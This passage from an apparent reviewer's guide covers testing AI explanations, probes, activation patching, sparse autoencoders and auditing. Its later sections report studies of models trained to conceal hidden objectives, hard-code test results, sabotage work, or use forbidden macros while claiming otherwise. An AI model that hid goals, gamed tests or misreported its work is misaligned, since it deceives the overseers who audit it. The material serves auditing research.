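| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3. That is a benefit, but a 3 means undecided, and a reviewer has to pass or fail the product. Only people who had both a warning and the concept method rejected the faulty model.

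*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic about detecting unknown spurious features. It compares explanations of a faulty model with those of a sound one and concludes that some methods may reveal the difference. This is compatible with the 2022 figures from Adebayo and colleagues, in which the two networks' maps of untagged pictures had a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four attribution methods, where 1 means identical. However, a reviewer usually has only the supplier's model and no sound version to compare it with. Even with both, the reviewer could not tell from a difference between two maps which feature caused the fault.

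Reviewers should list possible causes of faults before looking at any explanation. For most products, the list should include where each record came from, who entered it, which equipment they used, when they collected it and how they filled in missing values. Reviewers can then choose cases that contain each possible cause.

### Data scientists reading charts

Loan records are easier to check than images in one respect, because the broker's name has its own column and a list of attributions includes it even if the reviewer doesn't suspect it. A fault within a legitimate column is harder to see. For example, if an engineer replaced missing incomes with the average, "income" would appear near the top of the list, where the reviewer expects it.

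*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested faults of this kind with 11 data scientists at a large technology company. The participants received census records and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six had a generalised additive model, which they could read directly, and five had SHAP charts for a model made of boosted trees.

The researchers had changed the age of 10 per cent of the high earners to 38, the average, so the predictions jumped at that age. Four of the 11 participants noticed a problem. Three noticed that education appeared in two columns, three questioned the arbitrary bands for working hours, and one noticed that three of the job categories meant the same thing. In total, participants made 11 of a possible 44 detections, even though the researchers asked about each affected feature and counted any sign of confusion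 or suspicion as a detection.

The participants were nevertheless confident, rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the jump at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, the researchers showed some participants charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than those who saw the correct charts, but rated it about as ready for deployment. People using the additive model read their charts more accurately than people using SHAP, which is some evidence in favour of readable models. Kaur and colleagues' results show that a data scientist's confidence in a chart is poor evidence that the model is sound. Because the study had no group without a tool, it could not test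 whether the tools helped or harmed.

### Plain tests for the same faults

Simple tests would have exposed most of these planted faults. The pictures of empty backgrounds showed that the bird and dog network was not using the animals to classify images, and adding the hospital tag to other X-rays showed that another network relied on the tag. A count of people by age would have shown too many 38-year-olds among the high earners.

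Two such tests would expose the original loan model, which uses only the broker's name. The reviewer can first split the model's accuracy on the held-back loans by broker. The model judges 95 per cent of applicants from other brokers correctly, but only 60 per cent of those from the suspect broker, all of whom it declines. The reviewer can then put the suspect broker's name on the 900 approved applications and run them again, and the model declines all 900. This is the same measurement that Adebayo and colleagues used to decide which networks were faulty, and it needs no explanation method.

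Plain tests also find a fault only if somebody thinks to run the right one, but a reviewer can use software to split the results by every column in the lender's records, including columns the model never received, such as the branch or the month of application. With 100 such groups, about five will look unusual by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold, so the reviewer should check any surprising group against new data.

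This does not work for a pattern that nobody recorded, such as blur in a photograph. Attributions may suggest such a pattern when a table would not, and a reviewer with access to the network's internals can also search them for it. It is therefore sensible to run the plain tests first, then use explanations to investigate odd results and look for other suspected patterns, and finally confirm each pattern by changing the input.

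### Readable models and people's mistakes

Unlike the reviewer, a loan officer using the product has a few minutes to decide one case and needs to know whether its score is wrong.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and only some people could see its weights. Everyone saw the same predictions for the apartments used in the comparison, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

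As expected, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions for ordinary apartments no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its weights hidden. They could have done better by following the model more closely, since it was more accurate than they were.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see that weight corrected the estimate less than people who could not. The result held in a second experiment with prices typical of the whole country.

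In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model's, and seeing the weights was no longer a disadvantage. In the fourth, the disadvantage returned for people who saw no warning, but essentially vanished for people who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights gave people so much to read that they didn't notice the apartment was unusual.

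Readable models can still be useful in a review. The researchers read the model's weights to work out which apartments it would misprice. A reviewer with time to study a model can use its weights to predict its failures, but someone deciding a single case may do better with a short warning. The lender could therefore give the scorecard to its validation team and show officers a warning when an application is unlike those in the training data.

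### Explanations and acceptance of wrong advice

Many early experiments reported that explanations helped people make better decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, the AI 87 per cent, and people with the AI's help 75 per cent. In such a test, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will probably improve their results, even if they cannot tell when it is wrong.

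Suppose loan officers accept 80 per cent of the product's right recommendations and 80 per cent of its wrong ones, and explanations raise both rates to 90 per cent. If 80 per cent of the recommendations are right, the officers' share of correct decisions rises from 68 to 74 per cent. A supplier could truthfully advertise this improvement, even though the officers would now overrule only 10 per cent of the wrong recommendations instead of 20 per cent.

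Bansal and colleagues tested explanations on cases where the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged the sentiment of beer and book reviews or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. However, adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing only the AI's answer and its confidence. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

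The researchers also tried explaining the alternative answer whenever the AI was unsure. This seemed to move people's agreement in the right direction, but it did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

### Trials and meta-analyses from 2025 and 2026

More recent evidence mostly confirms these results. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined experiments from 27 articles on classification tasks. AI advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations over no help, but by only 0.09 over the same kind of advice without explanations, a comparison based on 7,706 participants. The smaller improvement would put the average person given explanations ahead of about 54 per cent of people given advice alone.

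Even that gain may be overstated. In the studies least open to bias, Haag found an improvement of 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.28 in those most open to bias. The improvement did not differ significantly between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples. Haag measured accuracy, so some of the remaining gain could come from people accepting more advice, whether right or wrong, as in the loan example.

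Explanations may help more when people also find out whether each answer was right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies, only 10 of which included conditions with this feedback. When people received explanations without feedback, the person and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 standard deviations better, although the uncertainty range included no benefit and a small loss.

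People plausibly need feedback to learn which explanations accompany bad advice. But none of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, so those that provided it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Loan officers also get very little feedback. They may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and they never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. To use this result, a lender could train its officers on old loans with known outcomes.

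Explanations written by language models do not seem to be an exception. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether students had passed a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. OpenAI's GPT-4o also made predictions, which were right about 67 to 76 per cent of the time. Some people saw only its prediction, and others also saw an explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

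No style of explanation significantly changed accuracy, even with participants learning the right answer after each case, though 20 cases may be too few to learn from. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, and a follow-up analysis suggested that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down.

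Marusich and colleagues compared explanations from GPT-4o, now an old model, with explanations from newer models. They did not expect people to respond very differently to the newer ones, but they did not test this on people. A lender whose language model writes notes for its loan officers should therefore run its own test.

### A test for the loan product

Asking officers whether they like the explanations would be the easiest test but a poor guide, since the data scientists who missed most of the planted faults were confident that they understood their charts. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring performance and recovery from errors as well as trust and confidence. Evaluation was one of the main difficulties that practitioners described to Dhaini and colleagues, and 73 per cent of the people they interviewed were dissatisfied with current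 explanation methods.

A reviewer could test the loan product's explanations as follows:

1. Choose 40 past applications with complete files. Ask senior officers who will not take part in the test to agree on the right decision for each.
2. Plant an error in the data that the model receives for 10 of them, so that the score falls on the wrong side of 0.20. For example, enter a monthly income as a yearly one, or add somebody else's missed payment. Leave the correct documents in the file, so that a careful officer could find the error.
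3. Run the product on the altered data to produce both the score and the explanation. If the reviewer changed only the score, it would not match the explanation, and officers could spot the mismatch without judging the application.
4. Divide the officers into two groups at random. Show both groups the file and the score, and show one group the explanation as well. Do not tell either group how many scores are wrong.
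5. Count how many wrong scores each group overrules and how many right ones. Record the time taken too.

All of this should happen away from live applications, so that no real applicant receives a decision based on a planted error.

Suppose there are 30 officers in each group, and the results are as follows.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores overruled | 120 of 300 (40%) | 90 of 300 (30%) |
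| Right scores overruled | 90 of 900 (10%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |
| Correct decisions overall | 930 of 1,200 (77.5%) | 945 of 1,200 (78.8%) |

Accuracy was slightly higher with explanations, and the officers might well say they prefer them. But if the explanations are meant to help officers catch the product's errors, as human oversight requires, they made things worse. Officers overruled fewer incorrect scores as well as fewer correct ones, so they trusted the product more without getting better at telling when it was wrong.

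To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in error detection from 40 to 60 per cent, the reviewer needs roughly 95 judgments of wrong scores in each group. Ten officers with ten wrong scores each would be enough if the judgments were independent, but one officer's judgments tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.2, each group needs about 27 officers. A smaller lender could have each officer judge half of the applications with explanations and half without, in random order, although what officers learn from the explanations may carry over to the other half.

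*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes another design, which reveals the prediction and the explanation in stages so that researchers can separate their effects. For the loan product, an officer would decide after reading the file, again after seeing the score, and a third time after seeing the explanation. Comparing the three decisions can show where the officer went wrong. But asking for an early opinion can change how people treat the model, as it seems to have done in the apartment experiments. The main test should therefore use the same sequence of screens as the finished product.

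Planting errors in a quarter of the cases also makes the test easier than real work, where wrong scores may be rare and officers less alert. The reviewer should treat the detection rates as optimistic and rely mainly on the difference between the groups. If explanations do not help, the lender can change the screen and repeat the test with new cases. For example, the lender could add a warning about unusual applications or ask for the officer's view before showing the score.

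A similar test works for refusal letters. The reviewer can give volunteers an invented applicant's records, which contain an error that led to the refusal. Some volunteers also get a letter with the explanation, and others get the letter without it. The reviewer then counts how many in each group find the error and choose to dispute the decision.

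## Look inside a neural network

The tests so far involve changing a model's inputs and observing its outputs. A reviewer who has a network's weights can also study the steps in between by recording or altering its activations while it runs. In principle this could expose a fault that none of the reviewer's test inputs trigger.

People who examine a network's internals often confuse the information it contains with the information it uses. A network contains information if somebody can work it out from the activations, and uses it if changing that information changes the output. Networks compute many things that never affect their output, so a reviewer who finds applicants' ethnicity in the activations has not yet shown that the network discriminates.

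### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that works from a network's activations, like the one Casper and colleagues suggested for finding out whether a chatbot registers its user's politics. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, train probes on language models roughly like this:

1. Collect texts and label each one 1 or 0, for example according to whether the applicant belongs to a particular ethnic group.
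2. Run the model on every text and record the activations in one layer at the last token (a word or part of a word).
3. Fit a logistic regression that gives each activation a weight and predicts the label.
4. Measure the probe's AUC on texts it has not seen.

An AUC close to 1 shows that the information is present, but a probe cannot show that the model uses it. The probe may even have learned something that only correlates with the label, such as the applicant's district. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) warns that people mistake a probe's correlation for causation, and recommends following the probe with an experiment that changes the activations.

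### Activation patching

Activation patching is such an experiment. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies one activation from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. The effect of component k is

Δ(k) = F(second input, with k's activation from the first run) − F(second input)

where F measures the output, such as the risk score.

A hypothetical version of the loan network also receives the broker's name and has four internal units. Every score starts at 0.05. Unit 1 switches on for a missed payment and adds 0.10, and unit 2 switches on for high debt and adds 0.05. Unit 3 switches on only when both problems occur, and adds 0.20. Unit 4 switches on for the suspect broker's customers, but its connection to the score has a weight of zero.

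The first applicant has both problems, used the suspect broker and scores 0.40. The second has neither problem, used another broker and scores 0.05. All four units are on in the first run and off in the second.

| Activation copied into the second run | New score | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 (missed payment) | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Unit 2 (high debt) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Unit 3 (both problems) | 0.25 | 0.20 |
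| Unit 4 (suspect broker) | 0.05 | 0 |

A probe could identify the broker from unit 4 without error. But copying unit 4 doesn't change the score, so the network doesn't use this information.

Patching results depend on the researcher's choice of inputs and measure, and Lan and colleagues say these choices can mislead researchers. If the second applicant also had a missed payment, unit 1 would be on in both runs, and copying it would make missed payments seem not to matter. If the researcher recorded the decision instead of the score, only unit 3 would have any effect, because it alone takes the score past 0.20. Patching can also put the network into a state that no real input produces. When unit 3 is on and units 1 and 2 are off, the network behaves as if the applicant had both problems together but neither one separately, and it gives a score of 0.25, which no applicant could get.

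### Circuits

Researchers use patching, or quick approximations to it, to search for circuits. In the small network, the circuit for the risk score consists of units 1, 2 and 3. A proposed circuit has to pass two checks. It should reproduce the behaviour without the rest of the network, and removing any part of it should make the match worse. A circuit that included unit 4 would pass the first check and fail the second.

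The search is much harder in a real language model. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by current standards, but it has 144 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 12 blocks that process each token separately. Mahale counts 32,491 connections among these parts. Patching them one at a time would be slow, so most tools use gradients to estimate each connection's effect, then keep the highest-ranked connections.

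A circuit is a claim about which connections the network uses, because connections are included based on their effect on the output. The claim holds for the inputs, the measure and the kind of replacement that the researcher chose.

### Sparse autoencoders

Units in real networks rarely have a single meaning, as they do in the example. One unit may respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that a network represents more features than it has units, by giving each feature its own pattern across many units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover those patterns. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

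x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x is the list of activations, each d is a learned pattern, and each z is the strength of that pattern for the current input. A "feature" here means one of these patterns, not a column in the loan records. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty, λ × (|z₁| + … + |zₘ|), which pushes most of the strengths to zero. An SAE usually has many more patterns than the network has activations in that layer. For Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 patterns. A person or a language model then reads the texts in which each feature is strongest and gives the feature a name.

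An active feature is evidence that information is present. To show that the network uses this information, a researcher has to switch the feature off or strengthen it and see whether the output changes. Lan and colleagues point out that a feature can stay inactive in cases its name should cover, so an inactive feature does not reliably show that the information is absent.

To test whether SAEs find the right features, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version of the test, where some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs reconstructed the activations fairly well, explaining 71 per cent of the variance. But three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the best recovered 43 per cent. They found almost only the most common features. This is a weakness in a review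 tool, because common behaviour is the easiest to find by ordinary testing.

They then trained SAEs on real language models while holding some parts at or near random values. These partly random SAEs scored almost as well as ordinary ones on how well people or models could interpret the features (0.87 against 0.90) and on picking out known concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on making targeted edits to the model (0.73 against 0.72). The comparison is a little weaker than these scores suggest, because in one of the three versions the patterns could turn by up to 37 degrees from their random starting points, which leaves room for real learning. Still, it shows that good scores on these tests are not enough to establish that an SAE has found the features a network uses.

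Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs make probes better. For each of 113 classification tasks, they selected the method that did best on validation data, first from five standard methods and then from those five plus probes built on SAE features. When SAE probes were included, they were selected on 14 tasks, and average performance on new data fell slightly. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled. When the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, ordinary logistic regression generally did better than SAE probes.

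The researchers used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to spot spurious correlations and mislabelled data, but later managed the same with simpler methods. An ordinary probe is therefore the better choice for a reviewer who already knows what to look for. The remaining argument for SAEs is that they might reveal something nobody thought to look for.

### Descriptions of activations in words

Newer methods use a language model to turn activations into text. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "Is the user a doctor?" A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes activations without being asked a question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) builds one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns an activation vector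 into a few short paragraphs, and the second tries to reconstruct the vector from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and the trained NLAs explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

This training doesn't directly reward true statements, and the descriptions often contain false ones. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, an NLA named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than details, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. These checks covered claims about the input text, which can be compared with the text itself. There is no similar reference for checking claims about what the model is planning or suspects.

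A description of a model's activations is at most evidence that they contain some information, and weak evidence at that, because the model writing the description may add its own inferences. Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by editing the description. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. When they added the difference strongly enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd.

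Other researchers are trying to make the descriptions more reliable. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) first reconstructs the source text from an activation and then has a separate model answer questions about it, so a person can inspect the reconstructed text. The method recovered the gist of texts up to 17.1 percentage points more often than the best earlier method.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) reports tests of four oracles on models with a secret word trained into them. Asking the oracles for a confidence number gave no useful signal. If the auditor could list the candidate answers in advance, scoring each one worked best. Otherwise, the best guide was how much 20 sampled answers agreed.

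A reviewer also needs to know how often a description mentions something that isn't there. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how the activations of fine-tuned models differ from those of their base model. Each fine-tuned model has a correct word that the description should mention. With one base model, "book" appeared in 40 per cent of the descriptions for models whose word was something else, so anyone who tested only the "book" model would have greatly overrated the method.

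### The search for a planted objective

The best-known test of these methods in a review was in 2025. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, Anthropic trained a version of Claude to seek high marks from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. It taught the model about 52 invented biases of these programs, such as giving higher marks to recipes with chocolate, and trained it to conceal its objective. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and samples of its training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

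This is good evidence that deeper access helps, but it doesn't show that internal analysis made the difference, because the successful teams also had the training data. One effective technique, which didn't use activations, was to make the model write the user's next message. The model had learned not to reveal its objective when writing as the assistant, but it sometimes did when writing as the user.

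In July 2025 Anthropic gave the same puzzle to AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent solved it in 13 per cent of runs, and that combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. Internal tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to success. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, and failed with one whose training data left out the documents describing the biases. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for those documents.

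Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with a different agent and an NLA trained only on general data. Agents with the NLA could now identify the objective without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help in any condition. This is the strongest result for an internal method in these exercises, but the researchers applied the NLA at a layer where earlier work on this model had already located the relevant feature. The output of NLAs trained on a later layer did not mention the reward models, and a reviewer facing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. Agents without any internal tool also did well when they could search only the early training data, which contained the incriminating documents.

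### Benchmarks with many hidden behaviours

Results from one model may not carry over to others. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

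| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus automated completion of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus automated writing of the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus automated answers with a forced opening | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changes to activations intended to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work from outputs. They need more control than a normal chat account gives, so a reviewer should ask for it when arranging access. The last tool worsened the results because the altered models often produced false admissions of faults, and the agent wasted effort on them.

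The usefulness of the internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the models. For models trained on documents describing their behaviour, with the weaker of two kinds of training against confession, the five internal tools raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. With the stronger kind, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. SAEs added little overall, but they helped in one case, where the agent found a hidden hostility to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with an SAE and in 1 of 16 without. The agent found it in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two tools that work from outputs.

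Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents with useful evidence did not always guess correctly. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, and its SAE features pointed to competitive programming. But the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating. A more capable agent than the small model in this study might make better use of the evidence.

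Behavioural review can work well when a model does little to conceal what it is doing. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, mixed three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work with two benign ones. An automated tool produced about 2,100 test conversations for each audit. A human auditor read the most suspicious conversations and classified all five models correctly within two hours. The automated summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Nobody had trained these models to conceal the sabotage, so the result doesn't answer the harder question from the 2025 exercise.

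All these faults were artificial, and training a narrow behaviour into a model tends to leave unusual traces in its activations. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore studied behaviour that had not been trained in deliberately. For instance, when asked about a short piece of code, Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for the function randomNum in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

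The researchers collected thousands of such experiments and showed an AI agent the original conversation and a proposed change from each. The agent had to predict whether the change would alter the behaviour. Some agents could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. None of the three tools improved the predictions. On Gemma, across 1,294 questions and several settings, they changed the agent's AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

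The reason seems to be that the tools can show what information is present in the activations without showing whether the model uses it. Their outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the NLA's output described one as causing the other for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that mattered. Karvonen and colleagues excluded patching because it would have let the agent run something close to the experiment it was supposed to predict. Their result is therefore evidence against reading activations to find causes, but it does not cover methods that change activations.

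### Uses in reports on real models

Anthropic has used internal methods to review models before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe several cases from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In the most convincing one, early versions sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions mentioned that language long before the reply began, often before any clue in the prompt. The researchers suspected that somebody had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

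In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 when the correct answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. A separate method that traces the influence of SAE features supported this. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a model told not to use macros used one anyway and included a line of code claiming that it hadn't. NLA descriptions referred to misleading a grader, though the model had written nothing about doing so.

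The reviewers may not have needed the internal tool. Karvonen and colleagues described four of the published NLA cases, including the language switching and the calculator, to older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. The models named the published cause among their first three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time. Someone would still have to find out which guess was right, but in the language case the training data confirmed the cause.

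In their reports, the companies also use internal methods to investigate questions that outputs can't settle, such as whether a model internally represents a task as a possible test without mentioning this in its output. For Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the tokens' descriptions referred to an evaluation. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations, and used this result as a rough guide to the error rate. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5 per cent of responses. On seven of those ten, no response mentioned being tested.

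A model's suspicion that it is being tested can't be observed directly, so the researchers checked whether their measure changed as expected. It generally fell when they made the test prompts more realistic, and it rose or fell when they altered the activations associated with being tested. This is a sensible way to support a claim that can't be checked against known answers. However, the rates are useful only for comparisons. On one evaluation, the measure flagged fewer responses than the number that openly mentioned a test. Karvonen and colleagues note that the reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 also use internal tools on such questions, and that most of the examples come with caveats about how far to trust them.

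### Whether two analysts would report the same circuit

A provider could offer a circuit as formal evidence, for example in its technical documentation under the EU AI Act. An auditor would then expect a second competent analyst to reach a compatible conclusion. Mahale tested this expectation in August 2026 on GPT-2 small, which had to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave the bag to", where the right answer is "Anna".

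Mahale listed the choices an analyst has to make, including how to score connections, what to substitute for a removed activation, how to measure success and how large a circuit to accept. Mahale took every option from a published implementation and registered the plan before the main run. One of the seven scoring methods crashed on this standard task, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's threshold.

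A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of where in the network the behaviour occurs (early, middle or late layers) and how many parts it involves. Two randomly chosen settings gave different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement (41.1 per cent) was that the behaviour occurs in the early layers and involves many parts. The next most common (28.5 per cent) was that it occurs in the late layers and involves few parts. An auditor who received both would have to conclude that at least one was wrong or seriously incomplete.

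Mahale proposes that the provider list the defensible settings with a source for each, publish the code that turns circuits into statements, and run all the settings. The evidence would be fit to file at tolerance α if the most common statement's share is at least 1 − α. Tolerances of 5, 10 and 20 per cent would require shares of at least 95, 90 and 80 per cent, and the actual share of 41.1 per cent is too low for all three. Even the vaguest version of the statement, written for a person affected by a decision and limited to two possible answers, reached only 72.9 per cent.

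The obvious objection is that the statements differ merely because the circuits have different sizes. Mahale ran controls for this.

| Control | How often two statements differ |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| All analysts use the same measure of success | 59.4% |
| The statement leaves out the number of parts | 57.3% |
| As above, and only circuits of equal size are compared | 27.1% |

Differences in circuit size account for much of the disagreement, so the headline figure exaggerates how often analysts would disagree about location. But the last figure understates the disagreement among smaller circuits, because all the circuits with 5,000 or more connections, more than a third of the total, produced the same statement. Among smaller circuits of equal size, the full statements still differed between 34 and 58 per cent of the time.

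Another control compared the discovered circuits with random ones. At equal sizes, statements from the discovered circuits differed 27.5 per cent of the time, against 42.3 per cent for random circuits, so the discovered circuits do carry information about the network. Overall, their statements were less consistent than those from random circuits, but this is another effect of size.

Mahale also checked whether the circuits were different descriptions of the same mechanism, and found that they were not interchangeable. Circuits that describe the same mechanism should get the same sentences right and wrong. Two circuits agreed on 60 per cent of sentences, almost exactly the rate expected by chance given their overall accuracy (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

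The filing rule spares a regulator from deciding which analysis is correct, but it has weaknesses. A vague statement can pass, since every analyst would agree that "the behaviour involves several layers". Analysts can also agree on a false statement, just as attribution methods that share a flaw can give the same wrong answer. The outcome under the rule also depends on which settings survive. Circuits almost never failed one measure of success, so that measure supplied 52 per cent of the statements instead of the planned 25 per cent. A reviewer who adopts the rule should therefore set the wording and the list of settings before seeing any circuits, and should test the winning statement separately.

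The study covers one old, small model and one task, and larger models might give more or less consistent results. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160m, another small model, but had not done so when the paper appeared. The AI Act does not require a circuit, so the result would not prevent a provider from complying. The study does justify asking any supplier who offers a circuit as evidence how many other reasonable analyses gave the same result.

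### Guidelines for checking internal findings

Lan and colleagues called for auditing standards in June 2026, two months before Mahale's paper. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of how a network produced the same behaviour. A third study later found that both were partly right but could not be compared because of the methods they used. A company would have had no good way to decide which of the first two to rely on.

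They propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed attempts and criticisms of published findings, and develop guidelines from them. They also want a system for tracing which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. Their first guidelines are broad but usable:

- Test the explanation on altered inputs and on data that the researcher did not use to find it.
- Use random samples or the whole dataset, and report the cases where the explanation fails.
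- Run the method on a random model or scrambled labels, as Adebayo and colleagues did with saliency maps.
- Change the activations to show that they affect the output.

The partly random SAEs are an example of the third guideline, and Karvonen and colleagues' results show why the fourth matters. For patching, Lan and colleagues also recommend trying several sets of prompts and recording how much the result varies. Mahale's study does this on a large scale and adds a threshold for how much variation is too much. A circuit could satisfy all four guidelines for one analyst's settings and still fail Mahale's rule, so a reviewer should ask for both checks. Lan and colleagues warn against treating the guidelines as a definitive checklist, and say that nobody should rely on such a system until people have tested it in practice.

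### Leads or stand-alone evidence

For now, a reviewer should normally treat an internal finding as a lead and confirm it by testing the network's behaviour. Suppose a probe shows that the supplier's loan network represents the broker's name. The reviewer can patch the relevant activations to see whether they affect the score, then resubmit real applications with only the broker changed. If the scores change, they are the evidence for the fault, and the internal work helps the engineers find where to repair it. If patching changes the score but changing the broker does not, the reviewer may have put the network into a state that real applications would never produce, and should not report a fault.

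A patching result alone can support a narrow claim, such as "copying this activation between these two runs raised the score by 0.20", but a broader claim, such as "this is how the network assesses risk", needs evidence from many more inputs and settings.

Behavioural tests cannot answer some questions, such as whether a model suspects, without saying so, that it is being evaluated. An internal finding may then be the best evidence available. It deserves some weight if the measure responds correctly when the reviewer changes the conditions, stays low when the property is absent, and agrees with a different method. The reviewer should still report the finding as an indication and should not pass or fail a product on it alone.

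Finding no fault inside a network is weak evidence that it has none. Every model in AuditBench's hardest group had a fault, but it went undetected in almost 78 per cent of runs, averaged across all the tools. The reviewer should plant a similar fault in a copy of the supplier's model and measure how often the same tools detect it before giving any weight to a clean result.

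## Judge a language model's own account of its answers

When asked why it gave an answer, a language model will reply in fluent sentences. This explanation is easier to get than any other evidence about the model, and people rely on it heavily. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers about chain of thought. In 21.7 per cent of them, a method or a safety argument depended on the reasoning text being a true account of the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of 35 medical papers. A reviewer should expect some suppliers to make the same assumption.

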